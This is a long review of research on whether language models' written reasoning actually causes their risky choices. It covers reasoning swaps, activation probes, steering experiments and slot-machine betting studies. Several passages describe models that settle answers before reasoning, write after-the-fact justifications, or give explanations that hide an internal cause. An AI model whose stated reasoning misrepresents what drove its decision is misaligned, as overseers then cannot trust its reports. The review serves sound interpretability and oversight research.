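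Twenty students and researchers compared the two models' reasoning with the predictions removed, and judged the trained model's more reasonable in 61.5% of trials. That preference is modest, given that the trained model's reasoning cut the untrained model's error by more than two thirds. This gives some further reason to doubt that the quality of the argument explains most of the reduction.

A better swap would remove every stated percentage, or change the percentage and keep the argument the same. If the argument favoured the lottery but the text put the lottery's share at 30%, the model's prediction would show whether it had followed the argument or the percentage.

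Even a clean result would not show whether the stated reasons were the ones that mattered. In another of their control experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with simulated choices that depended only on complexity, favouring the option with fewer possible outcomes. The model learnt to predict these choices with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the factors it cited, still behind several that had no effect on the choices.

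The trained model was also predicting what other people would choose. A statement that most people dislike risk is useful evidence for those predictions. When the model itself chooses between the $27 and the lottery, the same statement gives it no information about the gamble and no particular reason to choose differently. A model's predictions could therefore depend completely on its reasoning even if its own choices hardly do. Reinforcement learning also rewarded this model for reasoning that led to accurate predictions, and most models have had no comparable training on their own choices between gambles.

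### When the model makes the decision itself

The models in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* decide what to do themselves, which avoids the problem of predicting other people. In the main experiments, a model looked at camera images from Li Auto cars, wrote its reasoning and gave a navigation command. The researchers scored the commands with F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers.

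The model scored 72.14% with its own reasoning. The score fell to 11.84% when the researchers substituted a fixed passage that did not match the scene, and to 16.80% when they kept the model's own description of the scene but randomly inverted its direction words. The written reasoning clearly had a strong influence on the command, even though the model still received images that conflicted with the altered text.

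The second edit doesn't show whether the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning or simply matches words. The researchers intended it to rule out word matching, and they conclude that the model follows the conclusion. But a word such as "left" is both the conclusion and most of the command, so a model that copied the word would produce the same result. The gamble swap has the same weakness.

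The effect was also much smaller in a second task, where the model had to plot a path to a target. The average distance from the correct path rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched passage and to 1.88 with inverted directions. The model can't copy a path from a sentence about turning left, because a path is a series of coordinates.

A further comparison suggests that training largely determines how much a model depends on its reasoning. The study measures this dependence as

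c = log p(correct command | reasoning) − log p(correct command | padding),

where padding means meaningless tokens of the same length. For the model trained always to reason first, *c* averaged 1.81, so the correct command was typically about six times as likely with the reasoning as with padding. The researchers trained another model to reason first in half of its examples and to decide first in the other half. When it reasoned first, it scored almost the same (71.71%), but its *c* was only 0.31, or about 1.4 times as likely. When it decided first, it scored 74.04%.

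The two models were almost equally accurate, but one depended on its written reasoning far more than the other. A result from one model's gambles might therefore not hold for a model trained differently. Driving decisions involve danger, but unlike gambles they have no stated odds or payoffs, and most have a correct answer.

### Changes in the probability of an answer

Recording only which option a model picks can miss smaller effects. If an edit lowers the model's chance of picking the lottery from 90% to 60%, the lottery is still its most likely choice. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* measures changes in probability, although it edits the model's activations rather than the text.

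The researchers take the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it reasons first, remove them from the direct run and calculate

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed).

Removing the same number of other active features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the shared features supported the answers. Removing the shared features usually had the largest effect in the middle-to-late layers. High overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of a large effect, as questions with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than the baseline to have an above-average Δp.

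The measurement does not fully support the study's reading of a large Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning and a value near zero as a possible sign of rationalisation. The study included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, which leaves out every case where the reasoning changed the answer. Two runs that end in the same answer are also likely to share features that represent that answer. A model that settled on the $27 immediately and then wrote a justification could easily have a large Δp. None of the four question sets involved gambles.

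### Strong beliefs and weak ones

Much of the variation between tasks may come from how sure a model is before it starts to reason. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) examined this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities a model gave to each answer without reasoning as its prior belief, and used entropy to measure how evenly those probabilities were spread. For two options, with probability *p* on the first, the scaled version is

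H = −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)] / log 2.

H is 1 when the model is evenly split between the two options and 0 when it always picks the same one. A model that takes the lottery 60% of the time has an H of 0.97, and one that takes it 95% of the time has an H of 0.29.

The study's most detailed analysis looked at Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief in an answer was stronger, its reasoning tended to be shorter, with more support for that answer and less criticism of the alternatives. The reasoning was also more likely to end at that answer. When the initial belief was weak, the quality of the reasoning mattered more to the final answer.

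The researchers then swapped reasoning between Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. They chose questions where the reasoning supported a different answer from the one the receiving model would have given directly, and counted how often that model followed the reasoning.

| Questions | Receiving model | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
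| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

In all four rows, the model followed contrary reasoning less often when its belief was stronger. Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of it may be reasonable, because these questions have right answers and a confident model should reject a mistaken argument. The researchers also did not manipulate the beliefs, so questions on which the model has strong beliefs may differ in other ways.

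The choice of gambles can decide a study's result. Models would probably seem to depend heavily on their reasoning in a study that used only close gambles, and hardly at all in one that used only lopsided gambles.

### A small test with a model's own gambles

Researchers sometimes interpret models' reasoning about their own risky choices without editing it to test whether it affects those choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models have become more risk-neutral over time, and suggests that newer ones are better at applying a simple expected-value rule. It checks this explanation against the models' written reasoning, on the stated assumption that the reasoning reflects how they decide. But models discussed considerations other than expected value before some risk-neutral choices as well as before risk-averse ones. Removing those considerations from the reasoning could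 show whether they made a model cautious, which cannot be learned from reading alone.

The smallest useful experiment needs two lotteries, each offered against the sure $27. One is the original, and the other is the version with the same expected value, which pays $10 with 90% probability and $227 with 10% probability. Ge and colleagues provide a template for a larger experiment. They built 324 questions per model from three pairs of options with payoffs of very different sizes, partly by turning gains into losses and reversing the order of the options.

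Each option should come first half the time, because otherwise an experimenter could mistake a change in position bias for a change in attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster found that letting models reason before choosing a portfolio often made position matter more. Their estimate of position bias rose from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.305 to −1.141.

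For each lottery and order, the model would reason and choose repeatedly until the experimenter had 50 passages that ended in choosing the lottery and 50 that ended in choosing the $27. If the model chose the $27 in only 5% of runs, collecting 50 such passages would take about 1,000 runs. The experimenter would then delete every sentence that states or implies a final choice, which neither the gamble swap nor the driving study did. The model would answer again after one of six texts. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of answers in which the model chooses the original lottery.

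| Text before the answer | Model that follows arguments | Model that copies conclusions | Model with a settled choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Filler | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Argument from a run that chose the lottery | 90 | 62 | 96 |
| Argument from a run that chose the $27 | 25 | 57 | 93 |
| Only "I'll take the lottery" | 70 | 97 | 97 |
| Only "I'll take the $27" | 50 | 5 | 90 |

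The experiment needs 6 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 1,200 answers, with 50 for each combination of text, lottery and order. That gives 100 answers for each text and lottery, enough to detect differences of roughly 14 percentage points or more. If the experimenter can read the model's probabilities directly, as Lanham and colleagues did, the estimates become more precise without more answers.

The outcome to measure is the share of answers that choose the lottery, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) calls the risky-choice rate. That study also plots the rate against the difference in expected value between the options. Models that did not reason often had nearly flat curves, so their choices barely responded to the difference. An experimenter could use a wider range of lotteries to check whether written calculations make the curve steeper and whether filler leaves it flat.

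Swapping arguments between a model's own runs tests different things depending on how close the gamble is. Every run starts from the same internal state, so a model that takes the lottery in 60% of its runs cannot have fixed its answer before it began to write. Either the words it happened to write tipped the choice or the random draw of the final letter did, and swapping can show which. A model that takes the lottery in 95% of runs may have leaned strongly towards it from the start. Giving it the reasoning from the few runs that ended in the $27 then tests whether an argument can overcome that leaning.

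To help identify which reasons matter, the experimenter could insert the same claim into the reasoning for both lotteries: that the worst outcome is only $2 less than the $27. This is true of the original lottery but not of the second. A model that responds equally to the claim in both cases is going along with whichever option the text favours, without checking the claim against the lottery. Deleting one reason at a time, such as the comparison of averages, would show whether the choice depended on that reason or only on the overall tone.

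When an inserted argument changes a model's choice, it may have overridden an earlier choice. The condition with no written reasoning is only weak evidence of what that earlier choice was, because telling the model to answer immediately changes the prompt and may also change which option it tends to choose.

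## Reading the answer inside the model before the reasoning is written

Researchers can use a probe to predict a model's final answer from activations recorded just before the model starts to reason in writing. This leaves the prompt unchanged, unlike telling the model to answer immediately. If the activations predict the answer, something in the model already favoured it. Cox and colleagues used this method to look for pre-committed answers in five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

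The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, none of which involved a gamble. They judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of three things, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers used 500 questions of each kind to build the probe and another 500 to test it. They shuffled the A and B labels so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter instead of the answer.

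### Building the probe

At the final colon of the prompt, each layer of the model holds a long list of numbers, *x*. The probe is the average *x* for questions that the model went on to answer yes, minus the average for those it answered no:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

A new question gets a score for how closely its activations point in that direction:

s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|).

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no. Then *w* is (2, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. A new question with activations (3, 2) scores 0.83 and one with (0.5, 2) scores 0.24, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to end in yes.

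An AUC of 0.9 means that the probe scores a yes question above a no question nine times out of ten. Cox and colleagues built a probe at every layer and reported the best one, which slightly inflates the results.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
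| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Outside logical deduction, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. The probes predicted the models' own answers, including their mistakes. On the anachronism questions, the probe for Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an AUC of 0.988. The model got only 67.2% of these questions right after reasoning, so a probe that tracked the correct answer instead would have had an AUC of roughly 0.84 at best.

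On logical deduction, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning helped most on this task, raising accuracy by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out these answers while reasoning, so they contained less information about the answers beforehand.

That is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport (9.4 points), where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, the relationship is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A weak model's reasoning may lead to almost random answers, which would be hard to predict whether or not the reasoning helps.

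### Settled early but still open to the text

Cox and colleagues ran their deletion and substitution tests on 50 questions for each model and task, all of which the model had answered correctly. They replaced the reasoning with "..." or with a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of changed answers among the five models.

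| Task | Reasoning deleted | False reasoning substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 10–52% | 16–54% |

A model can keep its answer when its reasoning is deleted but change it when given false reasoning, because it can draw on both the prompt and the reasoning when it answers. Suppose the prompt alone gives yes log-odds of 3. With no reasoning to read, the model says yes 95% of the time. If false reasoning then subtracts 4, the log-odds fall to −1 and the model says yes only 27% of the time, even though the prompt's contribution hasn't changed. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model keeps it unless something in the text overrides it.

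A high AUC doesn't show how easily a model's answer can be changed. False reasoning changed far more answers about anachronisms than about social acceptability, although the probes were almost perfect for both. The AUC measures only how well a probe ranks yes questions above no questions, and a slight leaning towards an answer can be as easy to rank as a strong one.

A model may already have an answer even when the probe's AUC is low. On logical deduction, deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers, even though the probes did relatively badly. The models may have held the answer in a form that the simple probes missed, or worked it out while processing the few words that replaced the reasoning.

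Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, describes a case in which reasoning may have overcome an early leaning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo gave its activations to a second model trained to answer questions about them. Just before the recommendation, this second model predicted "walk" in five of the six runs examined that ended in "drive". Six runs are very few, and the predictions depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to the second model.

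### Pushing the model towards the other answer

Cox and colleagues ran steering tests on questions the model had answered correctly, pushing it towards the wrong answer with increasing strength. Pushes along the probe's direction changed more answers than random pushes of equal size for every model and task. An abstract of the same study under another title, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, puts the share of changed answers at over 50%. That figure means little alone, because a model that was only guessing would also change half of its yes-or-no answers, and the random pushes tended to level off at about that rate. The comparison is more convincing for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, whose answers mostly stayed the same under random pushes but not under pushes along the probe's direction.

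When a push changed the answer, the model often either invented a premise or drew a conclusion that did not follow from true premises. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally answered that "telling on people" was inappropriate, but after a push it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and approved. Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

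The limes case is evidence that a push can change an answer without first changing the argument for it. The cases with invented premises are harder to interpret, because the push may have led to the false argument, which then changed the answer, or it may have changed the answer separately.

Many responses were muddled. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind a random sample of 200 changed answers. It found only a false premise in 47, only a conclusion that did not follow in 40, and both faults in 108, and it judged the other five sound. Cox and colleagues argue that well-constructed false arguments are a sign of intact reasoning. The 47 cases with only a false premise support this, but the 108 with both faults suggest that pushes often damaged the reasoning as well.

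The researchers also identified the words that the probes' directions made the model more likely to produce. These included "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions. Cox and colleagues therefore think the probes found general concepts that determine the answer, rather than the answer itself. In a gamble, a similar probe might find a concept such as "guaranteed" or "dangerous", which a model could represent without having chosen an option.

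### Models trained to reason

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. The AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had almost no effect beyond that of random pushes, even for anachronisms. The researchers suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the written reasoning and rely less on an early answer.

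Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On both sets of tasks, probes applied before any reasoning predicted with an AUC above 0.9 whether the model would call a software tool. The strongest pushes changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while pushes along an unrelated direction changed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally said it could not play the song, but after a push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

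Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because it sends each token through only part of its network, which they say requires a different steering technique. The failure to steer it may therefore be due as much to the method as to how the model reasons.

How early the answer can be read also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared predictions of the final answer from a model's activations with another model's predictions from the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer could be predicted from its activations long before it could be predicted from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both predictions improved almost together. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the team used a probe that combined activations from many tokens.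 A simple probe's failure on a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the answer is still undecided.

### A readable signal that left wagers unchanged

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), a study of risk-taking, shows why a successful probe isn't enough. Alex Imas found in 2016 that people take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after a realised loss, which they have settled by selling up or paying. Walsh and Barkett asked whether language models behave the same way and whether the models' activations explain their behaviour.

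In a test that pooled 25 models, prompts described earlier gains or losses and asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The models' wagers varied with the description, but larger realised losses led to higher wagers rather than the lower ones seen in people.

Walsh and Barkett then built a probe for Gemma 3 4B in the same way as Cox and colleagues, by subtracting the model's average activations for paper outcomes from those for realised outcomes. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with a paper version and a realised version. The realised version scored higher in 91.1% of the pairs held back for validation. This fell to 80.6% for prompts that asked for a wager or an investment, still far above chance.

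The signal did not reliably predict wagers after the researchers accounted for other differences between the prompts, such as the topic and the amounts involved. Before this adjustment, wagers were 84 francs higher on average when the signal was one standard deviation stronger. The adjustment reduced that figure to 5 francs, which was not distinguishable from zero. Within matched pairs, the difference in signal strength had a correlation of only 0.072 with the difference in wagers, which accounts for about 0.5% of the variation.

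Steering had no reliable effect either. The median change in the wager was zero at all five strengths tested. Mean wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs when the researchers steered towards "realised", but also by 12 francs when they steered towards "paper".

This is good evidence that a probe can find information about risk without revealing what determines the bet. It is weaker evidence that Gemma's bets don't depend on whether a loss is realised, because the pushes may have been ineffective. In a separate check where the model had to label each scenario as realised or paper, the push raised the share labelled realised only from 14.0% to 19.8%. That check used a slightly different direction and repeated some instructions by mistake, but a push that hardly changes how the model labels a loss is a poor test of whether the label affects its wagers.

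Walsh and Barkett reply that steering in opposite directions should have moved wagers in opposite directions, even if the steering was weak. But noise could still have hidden a small enough effect. They also steered at only one layer and one position, and the best layer for reading a signal may not be the best for changing behaviour. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe for which of two tasks a model preferred generalised best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. Steering along the preference direction controlled the model's choices, while random directions had no effect.

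The two probes also differed in that Cox and colleagues' predicted the answer, while Walsh and Barkett's identified a fact in the prompt. A model may represent any fact it has just read, whether or not it uses that fact to decide.

Even a probe for the right concept can rely on parts of the activations that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to examine a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in slot-machine bets. A direction that tracked risk did not affect wagers, but one built from the models'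 own bets did.

### A prediction for gambles

Together, these findings suggest, but do not show, that before a model starts to reason, its choice should be less settled when it depends on arithmetic than when a standing preference can decide it. A model that always takes guaranteed money can settle on the $27 as soon as it reads the word "sure", but one that picks the option with the higher average payout must first work out that the lottery is worth $31.70 on average.

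Several studies besides Cox and colleagues' support the first half of the prediction. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 12 tasks. When a model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, the probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit. On simpler questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on multi-step puzzles. The model solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning, but the probe did no better than chance before the reasoning began.

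The second half has less support. Buchanan and Foster's models showed caution even when they had no room to reason, which is consistent with a standing preference. The steering result for preferred tasks also suggests that preferences can affect choices directly, although those tasks were not gambles.

The prediction might fail for two reasons. First, models do some arithmetic without writing it down. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that probes could predict, from Olmo 3 7B's activations at the end of the prompt, which digits it would need to carry in an addition. Attempts to control the carried digits mostly failed, so it's unclear whether the model used that information. Second, this ability is growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the length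 of task models can complete without written reasoning, measured in human working time, doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Leading models may therefore evaluate some gambles without the written arithmetic a small model needs.

A model may also take a shortcut, such as favouring whichever lottery has the largest prize, and then write out a calculation. Its choice would be settled before the calculation, even though the gamble appeared to need arithmetic.

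### Testing the prediction with a probe

The closest existing design is in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), which trained a probe to predict whether a model would take 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of a prize. Only the size of the prize varied, so a probe could predict the choice by detecting that size, without detecting a decision.

A better experiment would use two sets of gambles. In the arithmetic set, no single number would reveal which option is better. For example, a gamble with a 35% chance of $81 and otherwise $3 averages $30.30, which is more than a sure $27. A gamble with a 25% chance of $93 and otherwise $3 has a bigger prize but averages only $25.50, which is less than the sure $27.

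In the preference set, both options would have the same average but different risks. A lottery that pays $26 or $28 with equal probability averages $27, and so does one that pays nothing or $54. A model that tolerates small risks but not large ones would accept the first and refuse the second. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) provides 10,000 questions with equal averages and another 10,000 for studying the trade-off between risk and a higher average.

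Models do show preferences when the averages are equal. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when the gamble had the higher average and 2.6% when it had the lower. When the averages were equal, GPT-5.2 took the gamble 27.8% of the time, well below the 50% expected from choosing at random.

The experimenter would have the model reason and choose 20 times for each gamble, with the options in both orders. A probe would then use the activations from just before the reasoning to predict whether the model takes the lottery or the sure money. The gambles used to test the probe must differ from those used to build it.

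The model's choices also need to be equally consistent in the two sets, because randomness limits how well any probe can do. All runs of the same prompt start from the same activations, so a probe cannot tell which runs will end with the model choosing the lottery. If a model takes the lottery with probability *p* in half of the gambles and 1 − *p* in the other half, even a perfect probe would have an AUC of only *p*, which is 0.95 for very consistent choices and 0.60 for much less consistent ones. If choices were less consistent on the arithmetic gambles, the probe would do worse on them even if the model leaned towards an option just as early. Keeping only gambles where the model makes the same choice in at least 18 of 20 runs would largely remove this problem.

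For instance, an AUC of 0.65 for the arithmetic set and 0.92 for the preference set would support the prediction. But the 0.92 might only mean that the size of a risk is easy to detect in the activations. To check that the model uses what the probe finds, the experimenter would have to shift the activations along the probe's direction and compare the effect with that of random shifts.

If the AUC were high for both sets, the model's choices without written reasoning would help explain why. A model that takes the $30.30 lottery and refuses the $25.50 one has probably done the sum while reading. A model that takes both lotteries, or only the lottery with the $93 prize, is probably using a shortcut. If the AUC were low for both sets, the probe might be at fault. Han and colleagues checked for this by adding a known signal to the activations and testing whether their probe could find it.

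The experimenter could also track the probe's score through the reasoning to see when the choice settles, but the score is easy to misread. A model weighing up a gamble will mention both options, so a jump in the score just before "the lottery" may reflect only the next few words. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, activations just before the model mentioned a wrong option predicted that option 96.6% of the time, but predicted the final answer only 22.1% of the time, little better than chance. In a different test, with Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the option about to be mentioned. Training one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another to predict the final choice would help to separate the two signals.

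## Changing risk-taking inside the model: what it does and what it says

Walsh and Barkett could read a signal about losses inside a model but could not reliably change its wagers by altering that signal. Other researchers have changed models' risky choices by altering internal signals. When this works, they know one cause of the choice, and that cause appears nowhere in the text the model reads. They can then check whether what the model says changes along with what it does, but most studies of risk-taking have recorded only the choice.

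### Pushing a model towards the gamble

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering direction from Gemma 2 9B's own choices. (The study by Zhu, Xie and colleagues that trained Qwen to predict people's choices is a separate one.) The model repeatedly chose between two gambles that could each pay $0, $50 or $100. The gamble it picked stayed for the next round, and a new one with random probabilities replaced the other. The method assumes that a new gamble z′ beats the current gamble z with probability

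A = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)),

where π measures how strongly the model favours a gamble. If it favours one gamble twice as strongly as another, it picks that gamble two times out of three, and over many rounds that gamble survives for twice as many rounds. The record of 3,000 choices therefore gives an estimate of π.

The researchers then asked the model to describe each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations. They used regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted π, and this became the steering direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from the model's answers about how much it would pay for each gamble, and a third by contrasting words such as "danger" with words such as "safety".

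They tested the directions on four choices, including one between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding either of the first two directions made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. The direction built from words had little effect.

Both successful directions worked best at layer 39 of 42, when the model is close to producing its answer. The push may therefore have changed which letter the model chose without changing how it weighed the gamble. Zhu and colleagues also selected that layer because it had the largest effect on these same four choices, so their result probably overstates the effect.

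The study did not examine reasons for choices. The prompts used to measure the model's preferences included an instruction not to explain, and the tests recorded only the probabilities of the letters A and B. The researchers did look at other kinds of text, such as how the model finished a sentence about stealing a cable TV connection. Its completion described this as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts when the model was pushed towards risk, and as "not ethical" when it was pushed towards caution. The pushes also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 activities, but this worked best at layer 8, and each layer has its own direction, so the study doesn't show that one push changed both the model's choices and its opinions.

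### A feature for caution

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same model. The model had to choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, described in the prompt as higher risk, and US Treasuries, described as low risk. The prompt gave no probabilities, so this only loosely fits the definition of a risky choice.

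The researchers then increased the activation of a single feature, which a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts". As they turned it up, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. Instructions to be 10% or 20% more risk-averse made it jump suddenly instead. An instruction to be 100% more risk-averse also affected features for unrelated topics, one of them about half as much as the features for risk aversion.

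Treasuries were option 2, so the feature might have made the model more likely to pick option 2 regardless of risk. A second question makes this less likely. The model had to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million (option 1) and one worth $7 million (option 2). It kept choosing the better project however far the researchers turned up the feature. When they instead gave it increasingly strong instructions to be risk-averse, it eventually chose the worse one.

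The prompt for the investment choice told the model to answer "with no explanation", so again there were no stated reasons to check. Chen and colleagues compared stated reasons with internal causes only for economic forecasts. The model read news articles and predicted whether each of 14 economic measures would rise or fall. The researchers multiplied each feature's activation by its estimated influence on the forecast, then combined the results into 46 topics. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to divide 100 points among the topics it considered relevant.

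On average, the two sets of scores partly agreed, with a statistically significant correlation for ten of the 14 measures. The abstract calls this "a stark disconnect", whereas the body of the paper calls even partial agreement "a remarkable capability". The results fit the second description better, but averages over many articles are weak evidence of whether the model can explain any one forecast.

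In one example, a push changed both the model's forecast and its explanation. When the researchers asked how a housing crisis would affect the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, the model predicted a rise because nervous investors would buy the bills. That reasoning is wrong, because higher demand lowers the rate. After the researchers turned up a feature associated with quantitative easing (bond-buying by central banks), the model predicted a fall and said that central banks cut rates in a crisis. The explanation came after the forecast, so it did not cause it. The push may have changed both directly, or the model may have written a new explanation to fit its new forecast.

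### Betting on a slot machine

Lee and colleagues had six models play a simulated slot machine, which let them chase their losses in a way that a single investment choice doesn't. The machine paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each bet lost 10% on average. Every game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. In half the games every stake was $10, and in the other half the model chose a stake between $5 and $100 each round.

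| Model | Bankrupt with $10 stakes | Bankrupt when choosing its stakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Larger bets do not fully explain the difference. In another test, which set a maximum bet, three of the models went bankrupt more often when they could bet any amount up to the maximum than when they had to bet the maximum every round. The average gap was 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the maximum.

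Being able to change the stake between rounds seems to matter most. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when every stake was $70, in 5% when it picked one stake and kept it, and in 85% when it could pick again each round. With a fixed stake it usually stopped after its first loss, so much of the increase came from continuing to play.

The researchers then tried to change Gemma's and Llama's bets by altering the models' activations. They identified rounds in which the bet was unusually large or small for the model's balance and the stage of the game, and subtracted the average activations for the small bets from those for the large ones to get a direction. In Gemma, adding each unit of this direction raised the bet by about 4.6% of the balance, far more than random directions did. Removing the direction reduced Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to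 15.9%.

Two other interventions had no reliable effect. The first pushed the model's activations along a direction built from sparse-autoencoder features that predicted how aggressively the model would bet. The second was patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Telling Gemma to set a target raised its average bet from 5.1% of its balance to 21.6%. The researchers copied activations at one layer from runs with this instruction into runs without it, but the bets stayed between 6.8% and 8.1%.

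Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that predicts risk differs from the one that controls the bet. Their follow-up suggests that this conclusion is too general. When they built the predictor from Gemma's raw activations instead of sparse-autoencoder features, steering the model along the predictor's direction raised the average bet from 3.4% to 20.6% of the balance. This suggests that the problem came from the sparse features, not from using a predictor to steer, although they did not compare the result with random directions.

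The researchers also searched the models' written reasoning for keywords, though only in games without internal pushes. Talk of recovering losses became more common in five of the six models when they could choose their stakes, and in all six when the prompt told them to set a target. But a keyword search can't distinguish replies that favour chasing losses from replies that reject it. The study lists a reply from GPT-4.1-mini as an example of loss recovery because it says "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", although the rest of the sentence warns that doing so could use up the money.

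In the steering tests, the researchers measured the models' bets and choices but not what the models wrote about those decisions, so it is unknown whether a model steered to bet more would also write more about winning its money back.

### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

*Sparks of Rationality* goes further than these studies by describing how induced emotion changed the reasoning a model wrote before a gamble. The researchers induced fear or anger in Qwen3-4B by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a direction for it to the model's activations. Without either intervention, the model reasoned in writing and almost always chose the option with the higher expected value.

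Fear in the prompt almost entirely stopped the model from gambling, however good the gamble was. Anger in the prompt made it gamble even when the sure money was worth more. Fear in the activations had a milder effect, and the model still gambled more often as the expected value rose.

The reasoning also differed. In the study's example, the model chooses between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With fear in the prompt, the model writes that the gamble has the higher expected value but declines it because the user wants it to show fear. With fear in the activations, it writes that it is shaking and should avoid risk.

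The first explanation identifies the instruction that changed the choice. The second expresses fear but leaves out where the fear came from, so a reader would probably assume that the gamble itself was frightening. Besides giving an accurate reason or an invented one, then, an explanation may reflect a real internal influence without revealing its source.

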